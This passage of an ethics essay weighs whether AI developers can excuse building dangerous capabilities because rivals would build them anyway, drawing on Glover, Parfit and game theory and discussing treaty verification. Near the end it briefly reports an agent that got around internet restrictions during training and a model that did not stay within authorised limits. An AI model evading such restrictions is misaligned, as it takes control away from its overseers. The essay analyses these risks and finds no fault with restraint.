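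The fair comparison is often between getting a benefit sooner and getting it later. Suppose a risky system would deliver a set of cures two years before a safer one. If the cures prevented every death in the world, having them two years earlier would save about 124 million people, or 1.6% of everyone alive. An extra extinction risk above 1.6% would kill more people on average than the earlier cures saved. Real cures would prevent only some deaths, so the highest risk they could justify would be lower, and lower still for anyone who cares about future people or thinks that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

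Sometimes the benefit depends on the dangerous capability. An AI laboratory assistant that plans its own experiments may save researchers years of work, and one that helps develop vaccines may need facts that would also help a terrorist. The developer can fairly count those benefits, which justify giving researchers restricted access but don't justify offering the same capability to every chatbot user.

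A company might also argue that sales of a general-purpose agent pay for its medical research. But governments, charities or sales of safer products could fund that research instead. The company might mean that investors won't fund medicine without a dangerous product to sell, but investors could choose otherwise.

The case for the cyber models depends on the break-ins they prevent. The 170,000 daily deaths Bostrom cites are relevant to that case only if repairing software brings the cures sooner.

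A developer also may not have time to wait for a safer system. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a company ahead of its rivals to use its lead for extra precautions, but he thinks current leads are only a few months. A five-year wait would require the company's competitors to wait as well.

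## Whether it matters that someone else would build it

A developer whose competitors won't wait can also offer what is probably the most familiar excuse. OpenAI, for example, could say that if it stopped building models that attack software, somebody else would build them, and the people at risk would be no safer. If this excuse works, premise 4 of the argument against building is false.

People use "someone else would build it" to make several different arguments. Suppose a government laboratory asks a chemist to make a new nerve gas. He might accept because a colleague will make it if he refuses, which is the replacement argument. He might accept because the colleague is careless and would probably spill it, which is the lesser-evil argument. Or he might accept because an enemy will soon have the gas and nobody can design a working gas mask without a sample, which is the defence argument.

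The replacement argument has a factual premise, that a rival would build the same capability about as soon and make it about as dangerous. It also has a moral premise, that an act can't be wrong if refusing would leave nobody better off. A developer who relies on this argument needs evidence about a particular rival, for example that it is close to completing a similar model.

The lesser-evil argument also assumes that somebody will build the capability, with the further claim that people are safer if a careful developer is in the lead. Supporting that claim requires evidence that this developer is more careful than the others and will stay so under pressure, and that its work holds the others back or makes them safer.

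The defence argument assumes that hostile people will have the capability, that defenders can protect people by having it too, and that no safer defence would be enough. The developer also has to show that hostile people can't steal what it builds.

A company can't use the first two arguments together for the same capability, because a careful developer can't make people much safer if it makes no difference who builds the model.

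### The weapons scientist's excuse

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the replacement argument in a 1975 paper, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He describes a scientist who thinks it would be better if his country did no research on chemical and biological weapons, but who says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover notes that this excuse would defend almost anything, because somebody will always take a job as a hired killer or a police torturer. Most of us wouldn't take the excuse seriously in those cases, but Glover thinks it is very hard to refute, especially for people who judge acts by their consequences.

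Sometimes people say that an act makes no difference when it makes a very small one. During a power shortage, a man who leaves his heater on may lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second. Glover thinks he has still done a little harm, and supports this with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are having lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl of beans. Before the next raid the bandits develop moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, so the villagers end up just as hungry, although no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, or one lunch, and calls this the principle of divisibility.

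Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of lecture notes on the paper, records a student's objection that a fraction of a harm may be too small to make an act wrong, as with one person's share of the smog in Los Angeles. This objection hardly applies to a frontier developer, since only a few companies build the most capable systems. But dividing a harm among the people who contribute to it doesn't refute the argument that someone else would build the system anyway. If one bandit stayed at home and someone else took his place, the villagers would lose just as many beans.

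Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, rejects another reply, which is to ask what would happen if every developer built the capability. He argues that a fair description of an act must include whatever affects its results, so the question becomes what would happen if every developer built a capability that a rival would otherwise have built. The answer is again that refusing would change nothing.

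Derek Parfit offered a better reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit denies that this clears them. He argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

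Parfit's principle fits AI well when several companies are building the same thing. If two companies each build a model that can shut down hospitals, neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other. The principle fits less well if the rival is only waiting, because then only one company has acted. That company is more like a hired killer who takes a contract that another killer would have accepted. Someone who judges acts only by results may struggle to condemn him. Anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it will still hold him responsible for the killing, even though someone else would have done it.

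The factual premise is also weaker for a company than for a scientist. A laboratory with one vacancy hires one chemist, so a refusal only changes who gets the job, but AI companies don't take turns. Suppose two companies each plan a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster by itself. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

and if one abstains, it is 2%. The replacement argument does better with misuse. A criminal who wants to attack a hospital needs only one good hacking tool, so withdrawing one of two equal tools may hardly slow him down. A company may therefore have some excuse for adding a second hacking tool, but much less for adding a second set of agents that might escape control.

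### What changes when one developer abstains

Refusing to build a risky capability can delay it, even if a rival eventually builds it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. In the invented country with 1,000 would-be killers, an AI capability raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 9.5%. Delaying that capability by six months would spare people about 4 percentage points of risk, and defenders could use the time to repair software.

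A developer's choice also affects where talent and money go. Glover points out that a scientist who turns down weapons work can look for something more useful to do, whereas the person who takes the job might not have done anything useful instead. Similarly, a frontier developer employs scarce engineers and attracts investment that could pay for safer systems. If it makes a fortune from a hacking model, investors will be more willing to fund the next one. But if it declines to build one, its engineers and investors might move to a less careful competitor.

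Refusing on principle can also influence other people, and it lets someone campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that an obscure scientist may have little influence, while a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter a lot. Frontier developers are more like Russell. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, observes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that governments find it much easier to require practices that AI companies already follow. A company that leaves out a capability and stays in business therefore makes a law against that capability more likely.

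Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. When people sell a currency, others trust it less and sell too. Both restraint and racing might spread among AI companies in the same way.

Nobody can promise that one company's restraint will start a spiral, but a small chance of doing so may be worth a lot. Kagan (2011) discusses acts that are bad together although each seems to make no difference, and argues that some act must be the one that triggers the harm. Since nobody knows which, each act carries a small chance of making a large difference. Suppose one developer's restraint has a 1% chance of leading the whole industry to drop a capability that has a 2% chance of killing everyone. The average number of lives saved is

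0.01 × 0.02 × 8 × 10⁹ = 1.6 million

even though the restraint will almost certainly achieve nothing. The figures are invented, and a developer might think that 1% is far too high. But it would then be arguing about the size of a difference, not claiming that there is none.

### Whether a careful developer in front helps

The lesser-evil argument has shaped the AI industry. According to Häggström's summary of the history, DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI later helped bring about Anthropic and xAI. Each group could have sincerely believed that it would be the safer developer, but the result is four companies in the race instead of one.

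That matters because a careful developer usually joins the careless ones rather than replacing them. Suppose a careful developer's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless developer's has a 10% chance. If the careful developer takes the other's place, the risk falls from 10% to 2%. If both build and the risks are independent, it rises to

1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8%

The careful developer would have to cut its rival's risk from 10% to about 8% just to leave people no worse off than if the careful developer had never existed.

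It might do this by inventing safeguards that others copy, or by persuading governments to require them. Karnofsky believes that because of its policy, Anthropic built stronger protections against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) than it otherwise would have. His claim is plausible, and although he is an insider, he is frank about what went badly. It is evidence that one company became more careful, but the argument also needs evidence about the others.

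A careful developer also has to use its lead to work on safety, which it can't do if competitors are always close behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises a delay until the company can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise applies only to very advanced models, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, and only while there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If a competitor were three months behind, the promise would probably never take effect.

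Leading in AI development also gives a company power that others may reasonably fear. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that, after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". They control large data centres and might influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

### Building a capability for defence

Amodei's larger fear is of authoritarian governments. He says China is second only to the United States in AI, is the country most likely to overtake it, and has an autocratic government that already runs high-tech surveillance. A developer might conclude that democracies need any capability that such a government will have.

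Glover gives an example that supports this conclusion. A country in a nuclear stand-off might ask what would happen if every country disarmed, decide that the result would be good, and disarm alone. Its enemies might then destroy it. Judging a country's restraint therefore requires considering how its enemies will respond.

Having a dangerous capability doesn't always protect people from someone else who has it. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them, but a second engineered virus protects nobody from the first, although a vaccine might. Scher and colleagues expect that some technologies will permanently favour attackers, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even for software, they expect a dangerous period when AI can carry out attacks before it has helped secure everything that matters. Defenders who have a good model early could shorten that period,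 which is the best argument for GPT-6 Cyber. The argument is much weaker for a superintelligence that its makers can't control, because it would be as dangerous to them as to their enemies.

A company that hurries to build a dangerous model before a hostile government does may also end up supplying that government, because the model could be stolen. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of building models within two years that would need protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much.

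Häggström answers the worry about China by pointing out that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American ones to destroy the world. This is a good reply when the risk is human extinction, which would be a loss for both sides, but it is less reassuring when the risk is surveillance or cyberattacks, which one side can use to gain an advantage over the other.

### Two developers, two sets of wishes

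What a rival's conduct can excuse depends on what the rivals want. Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to build a risky capability or hold back. In the first table, each most wants to be the only one that builds. The numbers show how much each result is worth to A, then to B.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both build and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

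Now suppose that both developers are frightened enough of the capability to prefer joint restraint even to winning the race.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this situation, which game theorists call an assurance game, A should hold back if B will and build if B will. If p is the probability that B holds back, A expects 4p + (1 − p) from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from building. Holding back is better when

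1 + 3p > 2 + p

p > ½

so A only has to think that B is more likely than not to hold back.

Neither table includes the people the capability would endanger, so showing that building it is in a developer's interest doesn't show that building it is permissible. Häggström similarly says that explaining the companies' behaviour doesn't automatically excuse it, and he compares some of their reasoning to always choosing the selfish option in a prisoner's dilemma.

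In a prisoner's dilemma, a bare promise to hold back is nearly worthless, because each developer gains by breaking it. A developer that abstains alone gets its worst result and may protect people only a little, so it has some excuse for building. But for the same reasons, it has a duty to support a rule that changes the payoffs. If a government fined every builder 2 points, building would be worth 2 instead of 4 when the other developer held back, and 0 instead of 2 when it didn't. Both would then hold back and get 3 each, instead of the 2 they get without the fine. A company that says competition forces it to build, while lobbying against such a rule, is helping to maintain that pressure.

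In an assurance game, no fine is needed, and a developer has little excuse for building without first seeking an agreement. It should offer to hold back if its rival does, and let outsiders check that it keeps its word. It may have to build if there is good evidence that its rival has already started. Assuming that the rival will build is not good evidence, especially since the rival may be building only because it assumes the same about the developer.

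Karnofsky denies that today's situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. But a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same. Neither table fits if the rival would rather race than have both sides hold back. Offering to hold back together would then be useless, and only outside pressure, such as a law, could stop the rival.

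### Pauses and promises in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. The company then dropped that commitment in an update that Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the policy's most significant yet. Anthropic gave a lesser-evil argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research. The company said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that it also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

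Karnofsky gives another reason, which doesn't depend on competitors. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced the company to stop, so there was enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He felt that pressure, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments. He also fears that if a company paused before the evidence of danger was compelling, people would think it was crying wolf.

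These are serious reasons for a more flexible policy, but flexibility has a drawback in an assurance game, where a firm promise by one developer makes it safer for another to hold back. Anthropic did keep a conditional promise. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable, very advanced model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay its own work until it can. This kind of promise suits an assurance game, but a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from it. Anthropic also says in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

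Karnofsky did not believe that such a policy would lead any frontier company to pause or slow down significantly on its own. Later that year, companies did stop some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training in August and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. In September an agent got around internet restrictions during training, and OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the company dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. In November, Anthropic also delayed its next generation of models.

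A company that can halt its largest training run can't claim that competition leaves it no choice. But these pauses lasted weeks or months, and OpenAI's followed incidents or failed tests. An agent that ignores its limits is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep GPT-6.1 Astra back. It is harder to give up a capability that works as intended and that customers want, and OpenAI went ahead with GPT-6 Cyber. We also can't tell from the pauses whether competitors would hold back in return.

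Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for others. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment and that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

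The friendly replies alone don't show that the companies are in an assurance game, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to slow down and so has reason to praise restraint. Letting evaluators in is better evidence, because the company gives something up by doing so and others can see whether it is keeping its promises.

A prisoner's dilemma calls for outside pressure, but the American government has so far applied little. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, and the safety accord that he and six technology companies signed that month is voluntary. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports a slightly more hopeful step, in which the two countries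 agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. Talks don't limit what anybody builds, but they can help rivals find out whether the other side would accept a limit.

### A treaty and the problem of cheating

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would let the United States and China lead a worldwide halt in progress toward superintelligence. It would ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for anything above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the upper limit is below what developers have already used. People could keep using existing systems. Nobody could keep chips outside monitored buildings with more than the combined computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

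A limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a system that once took 10²⁴ operations would take

10²⁴ / 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²²

which is close to the lower limit. They would therefore also restrict research on more powerful methods. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to stop the treaty from becoming useless.

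The obvious objection is that countries would cheat. China and America would each suspect the other of hiding chips. The draft relies on intelligence services, supply records, electricity use and inspections to find existing chips. Inspectors would also interview researchers, which is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Detection doesn't have to be perfect to deter a cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma above, building is worth one point more than holding back, whatever the other side does. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability d and the penalty is F, cheating doesn't pay when

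d × F > 1

Inspectors have to catch more than half of all cheats if the penalty is 2 points, but only one in nine if it is 10. But deterring most cheats may not be enough if a single secret project could kill everyone. The draft therefore lets countries go beyond sanctions and disrupt a forbidden project, though this might start a conflict. Scher and colleagues also admit that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

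Another objection is that a government could use the monitoring of chips and researchers to oppress people. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence built under present conditions might leave between one and ten people in control of it, which would be far worse. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is coming soon, but people who doubt that will see only the danger of the new surveillance powers.

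In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what it would take for a ban to protect humanity for thousands of years. They think the line between permitted and forbidden systems would be fuzzy, and that every party would still want the benefits of crossing it. Such a ban might need a strong taboo, like the one against human cloning. But a treaty that lasted a much shorter time could still be worth having if researchers used that time to make AI safer.

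Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the will to sign their treaty, so they propose starting with smaller steps to build trust and openness. A developer that blames the race for its conduct could support those steps now without stopping any of its own work.

### What employees answer for

An engineer, like her company, can argue that someone else would do the work if she didn't. Her claim is often more believable than the company's, because the company would try to replace her. But if only a few thousand people can do the most advanced work, her replacement may be slower or less skilled, and her refusal would then delay the project a little.

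Even being perfectly replaceable can be a reason to leave. Parfit imagines that four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. You could be one of the four, but if you go elsewhere, a fifth person will take your place and you can save ten other people by yourself. Your share of the first rescue would be 25 lives, but you should save the ten, because the miners will survive either way. Similarly, an engineer who is easy to replace adds almost nothing by staying and might do a lot of good elsewhere.

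The example also counts against dividing responsibility by the number of employees. If a company with 5,000 staff imposed a risk amounting to 8,000 expected deaths, each person's share would be 1.6 deaths. If it hired another 75,000 people, the share would fall to 0.1. It would be strange if hiring more salespeople made the engineers who built the dangerous model less guilty. Employees also aren't equally responsible. A researcher who trains a model to write working attacks contributes far more directly than a canteen cook, and an executive who can cancel the project is more responsible than either.

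What employees know about the risks also matters. Anthropic shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can't easily claim later that they didn't know. Under the company's policy, staff can also report breaches anonymously, and the company promises that no contract will stop them from raising safety concerns, so they can object without resigning.

Some people take a job at an AI company because they hope to make it safer from within. Glover considers a scientist who joins a weapons laboratory intending to work as slowly as he can without getting fired. Glover warns that constant deceit is hard to confine to one part of life, and that a person who comes to despise himself may stop behaving well altogether. An engineer who works openly on safeguards avoids that problem, but she should ask whether her safeguards make a dangerous model safer or merely make it possible to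 sell one. Deciding in advance what would make her leave would help.

Glover allows that a scientist with a large family, little influence and no other prospects might be justified in taking the weapons job. An AI engineer with several other offers doesn't have that justification. She can also talk to her colleagues, many of whom may be staying only because each expects to be the only one to leave. A company may replace one researcher within a month, but it would struggle to replace half of them.
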